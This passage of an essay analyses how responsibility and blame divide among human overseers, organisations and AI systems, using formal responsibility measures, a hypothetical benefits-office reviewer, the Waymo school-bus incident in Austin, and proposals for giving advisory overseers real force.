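That result gives the two possibilities equal weight, which may be wrong. Chockler and Halpern also describe a version of the definition that excludes unreasonable possibilities, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement based on what is normal or typical. In an office where nobody has ever read a request, a granted request is too remote a possibility to count against the colleague. But her filing one is a reasonable possibility, because that was her job. On this reading, her degree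 of responsibility for the lost flat falls to zero, while the office's remains one half.

Chockler and Halpern define "blame" separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what she believed before acting. In one of their examples, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

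### A hundred wrong decisions

Suppose the benefits system makes 100 wrong decisions and the reviewer spots 60 of them. She files a clear request about each one, never asks to change a correct payment, and the system accepts one request in five. It therefore corrects 12 payments and leaves 88 wrong.

With an override, she could have corrected all 60 herself. The 40 she missed would have stayed wrong whatever power she had. The missing override therefore accounts for 88 − 40 = 48 of the wrong payments, and the people who withheld it bear the most responsibility for those.

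Now suppose she spots one more error and says nothing, believing that the system accepts one request in five. There is a 20% chance that a request would have succeeded, in which case her silence was decisive and her degree of responsibility is 1. Otherwise the system would have refused, and if we treat its refusal as fixed, her degree is zero. Her degree of blame is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2.

If we instead treat the refusal as something that might have been different, her degree of responsibility in the other 80% of cases is 1/2, and her blame rises to 0.6. Her blame could then never fall below 0.5, even if the system refused everything. That seems too harsh on a reviewer who cannot change how the system treats requests, so 0.2 is the better figure.

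The table shows how the results change with the acceptance rate, treating refusals as fixed.

| What happens to her requests | Wrong payments corrected | Left wrong | Left wrong for lack of an override | Blame for ignoring one spotted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system accepts none | 0 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| It accepts one in five | 12 | 88 | 48 | 0.2 |
| It accepts 95% | 57 | 43 | 3 | 0.95 |
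| She has an override | 60 | 40 | 0 | 1 |

A recommendation is close to an override if it has a 95% chance of changing the system's decision. If the chance is 20%, a reviewer who stayed silent had a real chance of preventing the loss, but would probably have failed even if they had spoken up.

Courts do not usually divide responsibility so finely. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) describes the general rule in civil cases, which is that a court treats whatever is more likely than not as certain. Under that rule, the reviewer's silence counts as causing the loss if the system accepts 95% of requests, but not if it accepts 20%. A small change in the acceptance rate around 50% would reverse the result.

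Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts might learn from British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords held each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure, although Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma later that year. A court using the proportional approach might hold the silent colleague responsible for a fifth of the loss. However, Chiodo and colleagues are wary of making the human solely liable for a failure unless that person was malicious or seriously negligent.

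The fractions also do not measure how much each person should pay. Chockler and Halpern point out that in American law, one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink merely because another also caused the injury. If two people each throw a rock that would have broken a $100 bottle, and one of them has no money, the owner can recover the whole $100 from the other. Likewise, a degree of 1/2 for the office would not mean it owed the man only half his rent.

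### What an acceptance rate can hide

As in Theodore Urban's case, a high overall acceptance rate can hide refusals in the cases that matter most. Suppose the system accepts 95 requests to correct misspelt names, each worth £1 to a claimant, and refuses five about miscounted wages, each worth £5,000. It has accepted 95% of the requests but prevented less than 0.5% of the loss the reviewer identified. The office should therefore report separate rates for different kinds of request, or weight each request by the money at stake.

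The acceptance rate can also rise because reviewers give up. Suppose the reviewer learns which errors the system will correct and stops filing requests about the rest. She spots the same 60 errors but files only 12 requests, all of which succeed. Her acceptance rate rises from 20% to 100%, but the same 88 payments are still wrong. The office therefore needs to compare the number of corrections with the number of errors she noticed, including those she filed no request about.

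A low rate may have a good explanation. Douer and Meyer discuss the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion through unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own computer systems. Its chief executive resigned, but Douer and Meyer question whether people should always have to resign for ignoring such a warning, since many warning systems give frequent false alarms. A reviewer can give false alarms too. If most of her requests would make correct payments wrong, the system should refuse most of them. It is more informative to compare how often the system accepts her correct requests with how often it accepts her mistaken ones, because a system that accepts 20% of both is not distinguishing between them.

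Finally, a payment may change after a request but for another reason. The system might have corrected the man's wages anyway when his new employer's records arrived. The office could check by running a copy of the system on the same file with and without the request. If the payment comes out the same, the request made no difference. This check is easier with an advisory overseer than with someone who works back and forth with an AI system. Chiodo and colleagues warn that in an involved interaction each answer changes what the system does next, so it may be impossible to tell which answer affected the result.

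Showing that a system never responds to requests is harder than showing that it sometimes does. One request that changes a payment proves that the system can respond. But a system that refuses a hundred requests might still accept one worded differently.

### When the overseer does not know the rate

The reviewer may know much less than the office about what happens to her requests. Suppose the system has refused her last ten. A system that accepts one in five requests at random would still refuse ten in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so she might reasonably suspect that nobody reads her requests, but the refusals don't prove that asking is pointless. The same system would refuse 20 in a row only about 1% of the time, so a run that long would give her a much better reason to think asking is pointless.

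Because Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame depends on beliefs, a mistaken belief can change it completely. If the reviewer wrongly thinks that the system refuses every request, her blame for staying silent is zero, even if the system would have accepted hers. This would be too generous if she could easily have found out that she was wrong. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is zero given what he believed, but a lawyer could argue that he should have known, and given that knowledge his blame is high.

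The same standard should apply to the reviewer, but what she should have known depends on what the office tells her. If it sends her a monthly list of her requests and their results, she has little excuse for thinking they always fail. If it tells her nothing, it cannot fairly blame her for guessing wrong.

### How much of the result comes from the human

Chockler and Halpern's formula applies to one event at a time. Douer and Meyer developed a measure for the average human contribution over many decisions. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define it as

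Resp(Z) = H(Z | machine variables) / H(Z).

Z is the action finally taken, and the machine variables are the information the machine collected, its analysis and the action it selected. H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, calculated as −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where p(z) is the probability of each possible action. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains about the action once we know the machine variables. Douer and Meyer attribute that remainder to the human.

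For example, suppose a machine recommends "accept" half the time and "reject" half the time, and the person who makes the final decision follows 90% of each kind of recommendation. Knowing the recommendation reduces our uncertainty about the decision from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, so the human's share is 47%. Her share would be zero if she always followed the machine and 100% if her decisions had no connection with its recommendations.

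Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the measure on students who acted as factory inspectors, deciding which rectangles of different heights were defective. A red or green light showed how a system had classified each rectangle. The task was harder for some participants because the good and defective items looked more alike. In the first experiment, 60 students each worked with two systems, one that classified 69% of items correctly and one that classified 87%. In the second, 30 students did the hard task with two versions of the better system, one of which gave far more false alarms. The researchers compared the shares they observed with those for an inspector who made the best use of all the information.

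| Experiment | Task | System | Predicted human share | Observed human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | Hard | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| 1 | Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| 1 | Easy | More accurate | 47% | 60% |
| 2 | Hard | More accurate, many false alarms | 73% | 85% |
| 2 | Hard | More accurate | 12% | 43% |

The predicted and observed shares correlated at 0.98, so the model predicted well where people would contribute more. It was much worse at predicting the amount when people with the hard task had the more accurate system. These participants overrated their own ability and relied on the system too little. In the first experiment, they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light.

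The measure shows how much decisions depend on the human, not whether she makes them well. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would score 100%, so a larger human share is not always an improvement.

Participants judged their own contributions quite accurately, but after every decision they saw whether they had been right. A reviewer who never hears what happened to her requests has much less evidence for judging her own contribution.

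The published results do not transfer directly to an advisory overseer, because the human in these experiments always made the final decision. The model also assumes that nothing blocks information between the human and the machine. If the benefits office's software lost four requests in five at random, the formula would wrongly attribute the resulting uncertainty to the reviewer. The model further assumes that behaviour is stable, which is not true of a reviewer who gradually gives up.

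The model shows that formal power and actual influence can differ. In Douer and Meyer's example of an autonomous weapon, a human operator can overrule the machine every time. But if the machine is more than twice as good at telling targets from other objects, and both give the same weight to each kind of mistake, the operator's share in the results falls below 20%. An operator with an override can therefore have a smaller share than an adviser whose requests the system usually accepts.

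### Causal share and fault

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) describes causal responsibility as a possible prerequisite for liability and blame. Causal responsibility alone is not enough for either. Suppose a claimant's employer sends the reviewer a convincing but false wage record. The reviewer asks the system to correct the payment, the system does so because she asked, and the claimant gets too little. The reviewer caused the mistake, but she is not at fault if she checked everything a careful person would check.

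Chockler and Halpern illustrate the same distinction with a child who pokes at a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father. The child's degree of responsibility is 1, but his degree of blame may be zero because he did not know what could happen. They deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions, although moral judgements seem to need both. They also suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their degree of responsibility.

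A small causal share does not prove innocence either. In their 2023 article, Douer and Meyer give the human a share of zero when the system alone dictated the action, as when a car brakes automatically in an emergency. By that rule, the reviewer who filed a request and the colleague who closed the file both have a share of zero in the lost flat. The difference between them is in how reasonably they acted, for which Douer and Meyer propose a separate score:

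e^U(chosen action) / e^U(best action).

U is the expected benefit of an action, given what the person knew, and the score is 1 if she chose the best action available. The score was designed for cases where the human's choice determines the outcome, but we can also apply it to the choice of whether to make a request. Suppose a request costs £2 of the reviewer's time and has a 20% chance of saving a claimant £5,000. Its expected benefit is £998, so not making the request is the worse choice.

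The exact score depends on the units. Silence scores about 0.37 if we measure benefits in thousands of pounds, but practically zero in pounds, so the comparison is more useful than the score. Even if the system accepted only one request in 50, filing would have an expected benefit of £98, and a colleague who knew this would still have no good reason to close the file.

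## Remote assistants to driverless cars

Driverless cars can request advice from people, whereas the benefits reviewer writes to a system that never requests her opinion. When a car belonging to Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, encounters something unclear on the road, it can send a question to a person in an office hundreds or thousands of miles away, a practice called remote assistance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the answers as advice that the car's driving system "can decide to use or reject".

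Remote assistants are advisory overseers, although they look at a car only when it contacts them. Their advice can matter a great deal. In January 2026, an assistant gave a Waymo car a one-word answer, and the car then drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

### How a car asks for help

Seven companies described their remote assistants in letters to Edward Markey, a US senator who opened an inquiry in February 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the answers from Aurora, which runs driverless lorries. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, answered for Waymo.

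1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as a blocked lane, and sends a request. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend.
2. Waymo's software passes the request to a free assistant who has qualified to answer that type of question. The questions are often multiple choice, according to a Waymo statement in The Autopian's *A Lot of the Reactions to Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention*.
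3. The assistant looks at the scene through the car's cameras and replies with a fact or a suggested path, usually within seconds.
4. Meanwhile the car stays in control and keeps working on the problem. McNamara says that it settles the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers.
5. If an answer arrives in time, the car uses it or rejects it. The assistant then waits for a request from another car.

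Companies differ in what they show assistants. Motional's assistants see only the feeds from the car's outside cameras and sensors, while Zoox's also get the car's audio and its planned next action. If nobody replies, the vehicle has to handle the situation without help. Aurora's lorries are designed to pull off the motorway safely in that case.

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. McNamara gives the example of a Waymo car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car could check the suggestion itself because its sensors showed whether the path was clear.

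A remote assistant's factual answer is harder for the car to check. If the car requests help because its cameras cannot tell whether a traffic light is red, it cannot rely on those cameras to check the reply. The car's power to reject advice is therefore least useful as a safeguard when it most needs a correct answer.

### Assistance and remote driving

A remote driver controls the vehicle from a distance, for example with a steering wheel and pedals in an office. *Remote Driving* (2023), written for the British government by the Law Commission of England and Wales, counts someone as a driver if they do any part of this, even releasing a brake, or if they watch the road in order to step in immediately when there is danger. A person in an office who has only a stop button is therefore a driver if their job is to watch for hazards, but an assistant who looks only when the car asks is not. This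 means a company can avoid having its staff classed as drivers by telling them not to watch the road unless the car requests help.

The letters to Markey show that assistants' powers vary.

| Company | What assistants do | Can they move the vehicle directly? | Where they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Only by prompting a stopped car to leave a fast road at 2 mph, which they have done only in training | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines |
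| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve ones outside the car's normal behaviour | No | Michigan |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | No | Nevada |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | No | United States |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No | United States |
| Aurora | Give information and advice to lorries | No | Texas and Pennsylvania |
| Tesla | Advise the car or change its path | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Texas and California |

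"Advice" is an imprecise term for some remote assistance. A May Mobility assistant who approves an unusual manoeuvre gives the car permission, though the car can still reject the manoeuvre.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus was stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Its red lights were flashing and it had extended two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the side. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals.

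An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went past. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

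The NTSB has not said why the assistant answered incorrectly. The question may have contributed to the error, because it covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. A mistake about either would have led the assistant to answer "no".

The NTSB has not named a probable cause either, and its account is preliminary. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, which would put a result in early 2027. The agency was still investigating in November 2026, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

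The answer seems to explain why the car moved, but Waymo's cars had a history of passing school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, describes a fault in software that the company deployed widely in September 2025. Cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software determined that they were in its way. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault. It had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street.

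Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 the regulator began examining whether the update had solved the problem, because most of the incidents under review happened after the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

If the car would have driven on regardless of what the assistant said, the wrong answer made no difference. Waymo could test this by replaying the recorded scene with "Yes" in place of "No". Without such a test, the order of events is good evidence that the answer mattered, since the car waited while four other cars passed and moved only after the reply.

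### What the Senate inquiry found

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey in March 2026, reports that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with assistants overseas. Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. About half are in the Philippines, and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A specialist team in the United States deals with collisions and the police.

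Waymo trains its assistants with lectures, shadowing and simulations of real events. They must pass a test for each type of request and requalify every six months. Those in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence and training in local American road rules, but not an American licence. Markey's staff objected to this and to the longer delay on overseas connections. A message typically takes 250 milliseconds one way on these connections, compared with 150 within the United States.

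These reasonable concerns do little to explain what happened in Austin. The assistant was in Michigan, and the car was standing still in front of a bus whose stop arms stayed out, so an extra tenth of a second would hardly have mattered. The report nevertheless raised the question of whether a slow connection or the lack of an American licence was to blame.

Markey also asked how often the vehicles request help and what proportion of sessions change the vehicle's driving plan. The second figure would be close to an acceptance rate for the assistants' advice, and would help show how much the assistants decide. No company disclosed how often its assistants step in. Waymo called the data a trade secret, and May Mobility said its figures could mislead because companies measure them differently.

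Waymo says its cars settle the vast majority of requests themselves, but this does not show how many requests human assistants answer. The company provides more than 400,000 rides a week, so even one answer for every hundred rides would mean more than 4,000 answers a week. An average would also hide the difference between checking whether a seat is clean and telling a car that a school bus has no active signals.

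Senator Markey asked the road safety regulator to investigate the industry's use of remote assistants, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### Is an answer a decision?

The industry's position comes from a consortium of companies that develop driverless vehicles. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023) defines remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations "without direct control of the vehicle". It also states that assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions" such as driving.

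Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, quotes that sentence in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* and rejects the conclusion that assistants have no responsibility for safety. He argues roughly as follows.

1. If the car were sure enough to act, it would not need to ask.
2. So the answer can change what the car does.
3. Someone whose answer can change what a car does in traffic has a duty to take care over it.

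McNamara's letter challenges the first step by saying that a Waymo car may request more context even when it could confidently proceed. But Koopman's conclusion depends only on the second step. If "Yes" would keep the car still and "No" would let it go, the assistant is making a decision, however confident the car was beforehand. Koopman points out that if the car would do the same thing either way, the question was a waste of time. Chiodo and colleagues make the same distinction with their idea of a "real query", which depends on whether the answer can lead to different results.

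Remote assistants do not perform the whole driving task, as the industry correctly says, but they can perform part of it. The standard definition of the task, which the Law Commission reproduces, includes recognising and classifying objects and events as well as steering and braking. An assistant who confirms for a car whether a bus has active signals is therefore doing a small part of the driving, and that part can still affect safety.

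One can accept this without considering remote assistance a scandal. Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, wants people to treat the partnership between humans and driverless cars as normal. Koopman also expects cars to need human decisions for the foreseeable future, and objects only to pretending that the people who make those decisions play no part in safety.

### Permission to go and warnings to stop

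A car is usually less dangerous when it is stopped. While the Waymo car stood in front of the bus, it could not hit a child crossing the road. The remote assistant's wrong "No" let the car drive on, whereas a wrong "Yes" would have kept it there a little longer than necessary.

Assistants should therefore be much surer before they clear a car to go than before they tell it to wait. Suppose an unnecessary wait costs $1 and driving past active signals costs $1,000 on average, counting the small chance of hitting a child. If p is the probability that the signals are active, "No" is the better answer only if

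p × 1,000 < (1 − p) × 1,

which means that p must be below about 0.1%. An assistant who is 99% sure that the signals are off should still not clear the car. These costs are invented, but the required certainty stays high as long as the harm is much worse than the delay. Waymo measures its assistants on how long they take as well as on whether they are right, so it needs to make sure that they don't lose marks for taking time over a question like this.

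In a similar earlier incident, a Waymo car drove through a red light in January 2024 because a remote operator gave it an incorrect command, according to Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, apparently in reaction to the car, though nobody reported an injury.

Warnings to stop are less dependable, because the car may not wait for one. Koopman also describes a robotaxi from another company, Cruise, that hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. It alerted its remote centre but pulled over without waiting for a reply, dragging the trapped pedestrian along the road. Like the benefits reviewer, staff at the centre could not have stopped it, however well they did their job.

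An assistant can therefore have a lot of influence over one decision and almost none over the next. Telling a stopped car that the way is clear may determine what it does. An assistant who realizes two seconds later that this was a mistake can correct it only if the car still accepts messages and has time to act on them. Some companies allow for this. Motional says its assistants may direct a car to stop in limited circumstances.

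### How the law places responsibility

British law places responsibility mostly on companies. The Law Commission recommended making a licensed operator responsible for running a self-driving service and for any remote driving connected with it. Parliament then passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which makes an authorised company answerable for how its vehicles drive themselves. The Act also lets ministers license operators to take general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems on journeys where no one on board is in charge. Remote assistants would normally work for such an operator.

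The British rule that matters more to victims is in a 2018 Act, which requires the insurer to pay for damage that a listed automated vehicle causes while driving itself. Since a car that receives remote assistance is still driving itself, an injured child's family should not have to prove whether the software or the assistant made the mistake.

France gives the remote operator a more formal role. The French Ministry for Transportation's non-binding *Automated road transport systems* (2024) explains that only an authorised person with a licence for the type of vehicle may intervene remotely. They may tell the system to perform, change or interrupt a manoeuvre, or approve one that it proposes. The system remains responsible for carrying out the manoeuvre safely. The operator's instruction can prevail over the system's own action without making the operator the driver, so a French remote operator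 may have more power than an adviser.

The ministry also summarises a 2022 European Union regulation, which says that the remote operator "shall not drive". Authorities that approve a vehicle must assess the risk of the operator making errors or misunderstanding the system. Under such a rule, a manufacturer could not disclaim responsibility for an operator's wrong answer, because it would have had to plan for one.

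Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires a "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles, a person who can approve manoeuvres from a distance and switch the driving system off. The vehicle must not carry out an instructed manoeuvre that would endanger people, and must instead put itself in a safe state. The vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries without proof of fault and must have insurance that also covers the supervisor. The supervisor can still be liable for carelessness, but a victim can claim from the keeper without proving it.

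In the United States, the rules vary by state. Since 2017, Texas has treated the owner of a driving system as the operator when deciding whether the vehicle broke traffic law. The Austin school district sent its $300 citations to Waymo rather than to a remote assistant, EcoloAuto reports. Koopman says Oklahoma law holds the driving system responsible for traffic violations. He warns that if a careless assistant in another country told a car in Oklahoma to go and it killed someone, nobody would be responsible.

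That may overstate the gap, since the family could still sue the manufacturer over a defective product. But such cases are slow and expensive, and Koopman argues elsewhere that victims should not have to bring one when a human mistake plausibly decided the outcome. A law that names the computer as the responsible party should therefore also name a company.

Koopman prefers to hold manufacturers responsible whenever the computer is driving, even if it acted on bad advice, because the computer accepted the advice. He strongly recommends against holding the assistant primarily responsible, which he thinks would create a moral crumple zone. Assistants can still have a duty of care. The company can compensate the victim first, and then consider whether the assistant was careless or was given a poor picture and a confusing question.

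### Who answers for the "No"

The view that people are responsible for the signals they give when others rely on them best explains the Austin case. The assistant's job was to answer, the company had built the car to act on the answers, and the car moved after a wrong one. The assistant was like a driver who waves another into traffic, but could not claim to have been only doing a favour. If the pictures clearly showed the stop arms and the assistant did not look properly, the assistant deserves some blame. If the pictures were unclear, the assistant may still have been careless to say "No" while unsure, if the company had provided another option.

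A driver who is waved on by someone else must still look before moving. With a driverless car, that duty falls on the company, as in the benefits office. The car was at the scene with its own sensors, while the assistant had only what the car sent, so Waymo had to make sure that the car checked the assistant's answer as far as it could. Waymo cannot defend itself by saying that the car was free to reject the advice, since it designed how the car decides.

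The principle that people are not responsible for what they could not prevent does little to excuse the assistant, because a "Yes" would probably have kept the car where it was. The car could also have prevented the violation by rejecting the "No". Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, the answer and the car's acceptance of it each have a degree of responsibility of 1 if changing either one alone would have kept the car from passing the bus. The principle does excuse the Cruise staff, because the car gave them no chance to act.

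A duty to object and report fits remote assistants less well, because they have only a few seconds for each car and no time to take an objection to the board. They can still refuse to guess, ask a supervisor for help, and report questions that keep causing confusion. Waymo says supervisors give real-time support. It also imposes "instant decertification for mistakes", and assistants must retrain before they return to live work. Retraining makes sense after a serious error, but assistants may hesitate to report their own mistakes if doing so takes them off the job.

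Taking the job adds little to an assistant's responsibility. Assistants agree to answer carefully, and their licence and training make carelessness harder to excuse. But they do not choose the question, the camera view or the time allowed, and half of Waymo's assistants work in another country, supervised by outside contractors. It would be unfair to treat accepting the job as consent to take the blame for the whole system.

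The people who set up the service bear much more responsibility. Before the January incident, the school district had asked Waymo to stop running cars around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure they would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026). Waymo argued that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, and five human drivers did pass this bus. But the company knew about the earlier violations and could have kept its cars away from the buses while it investigated.

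In the Austin case, the Michigan assistant's single unchecked answer had too much power, since one word was apparently enough to send a stopped car past a school bus. The view about powerless oversight does not quite fit this case, because it blames organisations for withholding a power that would have prevented harm, as Cruise's design did when the car pulled over without waiting for a reply.

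## Giving recommendations force without a power to override

The Michigan assistant apparently sent a car past a school bus with one word that nobody checked. An override button would give the benefits reviewer similar power over 400 payments a day, and the office might have good reasons not to trust one person with that power. But the office could still give her requests more force than they have now.

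### Reasons to withhold an override

When errors are rare, a careful reviewer with an override can easily do more harm than good. If one file in 200 contains an error, her 400 files a day include two wrong payments and 398 right ones. Suppose she corrects one of the two errors but also mistakes 1% of the right payments for wrong ones and changes them. She has then fixed one payment and made about four others wrong. Her mistakes may be less harmful than the system's, since an overpayment costs the office money while a wrongful cut can make a claimant lose his home, but the office cannot assume that an override would help.

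People sometimes overrule systems that perform better than they do, as some students did in Douer and Meyer's inspection experiment. But an experienced reviewer who can read the whole file may have information that the system lacks.

People who make the final decision may not correct an AI system's bias either. The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch paper describes field experiments, published in 2025, in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system, either one designed to reduce bias or one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The experiments concerned bias, not accuracy, and the results do not justify leaving a biased system unchecked.

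Overrides can also make decisions less consistent, because two claimants with identical files may get different payments from different reviewers. A reviewer who can raise a payment alone is a much more attractive target for bribes or threats than one who can only recommend an increase, although a corrupt programmer could do more damage than either. The need for speed is a good reason to withhold an override from someone supervising a self-driving car, but a poor one in an office that pays people weekly.

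These are reasons to stop one person from changing a payment alone, but not to leave what she writes unread. Article 14 of the AI Act requires an override only where it is appropriate and proportionate, so an organisation that withholds one needs a substitute.

### A duty to accept the request or give reasons

After the British government cancelled school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, the exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades based on each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and students from disadvantaged backgrounds suffered most, according to TechDispatch. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual asked for non-disclosure agreements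 and engaged with the society only to a limited extent.

Ofqual could have promised to either accept each of its advisers' recommendations or publish its reasons for refusing. The regulator would still have had the final say over the country's grades, but outsiders could have judged its reasons before students received their results. They could also have seen whether the advisers had objected at all, which matters when deciding whether the advisers share any blame.

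Under a similar rule in the benefits office, a manager who can change payments would have to answer every request. The reviewer in the example above would file about five requests a day, one correct and four mistaken. If each answer took twenty minutes, the manager would spend less than two hours a day on them.

A manager could defeat the rule by sending everyone the same paragraph, so a reason should address the reviewer's objection. If the reviewer writes that two employers are really one company, the manager could answer that the tax records show two separate employers, but not just that the system has confirmed the payment.

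The office might also let the AI system write the replies, which would take little effort but could be worse than not replying. TechDispatch describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. When the software gave them a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation, they chose significantly less accurately. A fluent reply could likewise persuade the reviewer to drop a correct objection.

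Under this rule, it is fair to hold the manager responsible for refusing a request, and the reviewer for making the request clear enough to answer. The rule does not help the man if the answer comes after he has lost his flat.

### A request that pauses the decision

If the reviewer objects to a cut, the office could instead keep paying the old amount until someone answers her. She still could not decide what the man receives, but her objection would protect him while someone else decided.

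A pause limits the damage from her mistakes as well as the system's. Suppose each of her five daily requests concerns a payment of £150 a week that the system has cut to zero, and the manager takes two weeks to reply. The four mistaken requests cost the office £1,200 if it never recovers the money. The correct one saves a claimant £5,000. If p is the chance that a request is correct, pausing is worthwhile when

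p × 5,000 > (1 − p) × 300,

which means that p must be above about 5.7%, or one request in 18. With an override, her four mistakes would have lasted until somebody noticed them.

This works because continuing the old payment is reasonably safe. A new claimant has no old payment, so the office would need to make a provisional one. A lorry that stopped in the fast lane of a motorway until someone replied would be more dangerous than one that kept going.

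An office can defeat a reviewer's pause by letting it expire. If a paused cut takes effect after two weeks whether or not anyone has replied, a manager who wants the cut only has to wait. If the pause lasts until someone replies, any delay holds up the cut, so the office has a reason to reply quickly. A reviewer could also abuse the power by pausing everything, so the office might limit how many pauses she can use each day and make exceptions for emergencies.

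A reviewer who can pause a cut has some control over its timing, and so bears more responsibility. If she notices the man's missing wages and could pause the cut but does not, she shares responsibility for what he loses during the time the pause would have covered. Once a manager has considered and rejected her objection, the manager is mainly responsible for what follows.

### A deadline and a named person who can stop the system

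A pause does not help the other claimants whose employers have changed their names. To help them, an unanswered request should go by a fixed deadline to someone who can stop the system. The reviewer should not have to find out whom to ask, so the office should publish that person's name internally and appoint a deputy for holidays.

Stopping every payment to correct one would harm thousands of people. The named officer should therefore be able to stop part of the system, such as all cuts that follow the appearance of a new employer. This will still stop some cuts that are correct.

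The arrangement can be useless if an office appoints somebody too junior to use the power, or somebody whose bonus depends on keeping the system running. The legal scholar Johann Laux, whose proposals TechDispatch summarises, suggests that organisations rotate oversight roles or limit how long anyone holds them, so that overseers do not come to share the organisation's interests. But a new officer may not recognise a fault that the previous one knew.

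OpenAI has built a much faster way of stopping its AI systems. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That would be more than fast enough for housing payments, but it doesn't include the time before somebody gives the order. If the benefits reviewer's warning takes two months to reach the officer, a fast stop won't help the man. The office should also measure how long a warning takes to reach someone who can act on it.

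A halt also interrupts useful work. After an incident involving the AI model host Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in some research runs that could execute code. It also wrote that stricter security for its research environments had brought "great cost and delays". Because halts can be so disruptive, organisations will usually reserve the power to halt a system for senior people, which makes it more important that junior staff can reach them.

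Blame usually requires knowledge of the problem and the power to prevent it. An officer who receives a clear warning has both, and can fairly be blamed for ignoring it. The reviewer is responsible for sending the warning on time, unless the software sends it.

### A right to withhold a signature

If the office puts the reviewer's name on each letter to show that a person has checked the decision, she should be able to refuse to let it be used. If the system could not act without her signature, she would have a veto, with many of the risks of an override. A weaker right would let the cut take effect but require the letter to state that she did not confirm it, give her reason and explain how to appeal.

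This costs almost nothing, and it removes the false reassurance a powerless reviewer can provide. The man would learn in the first week that somebody in the office thought his payment was wrong. The officer hearing his appeal would already have the explanation about his employer's name. But a man who is ill, or cannot read English well, might do nothing with the letter, so this right is a poor substitute for a pause.

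If a reviewer refuses to sign, the office could ask a more obliging colleague. One safeguard is the four-eyes principle, under which a second person checks the first person's decision. TechDispatch distinguishes sequential review, where the second person sees the first decision, from parallel review, where neither knows what the other decided. Parallel review is better at preventing the second reviewer from copying the first. After a refusal, though, the second reviewer should read the first one's reasons before signing. Otherwise, the office could keep asking until it found someone who had missed the error.

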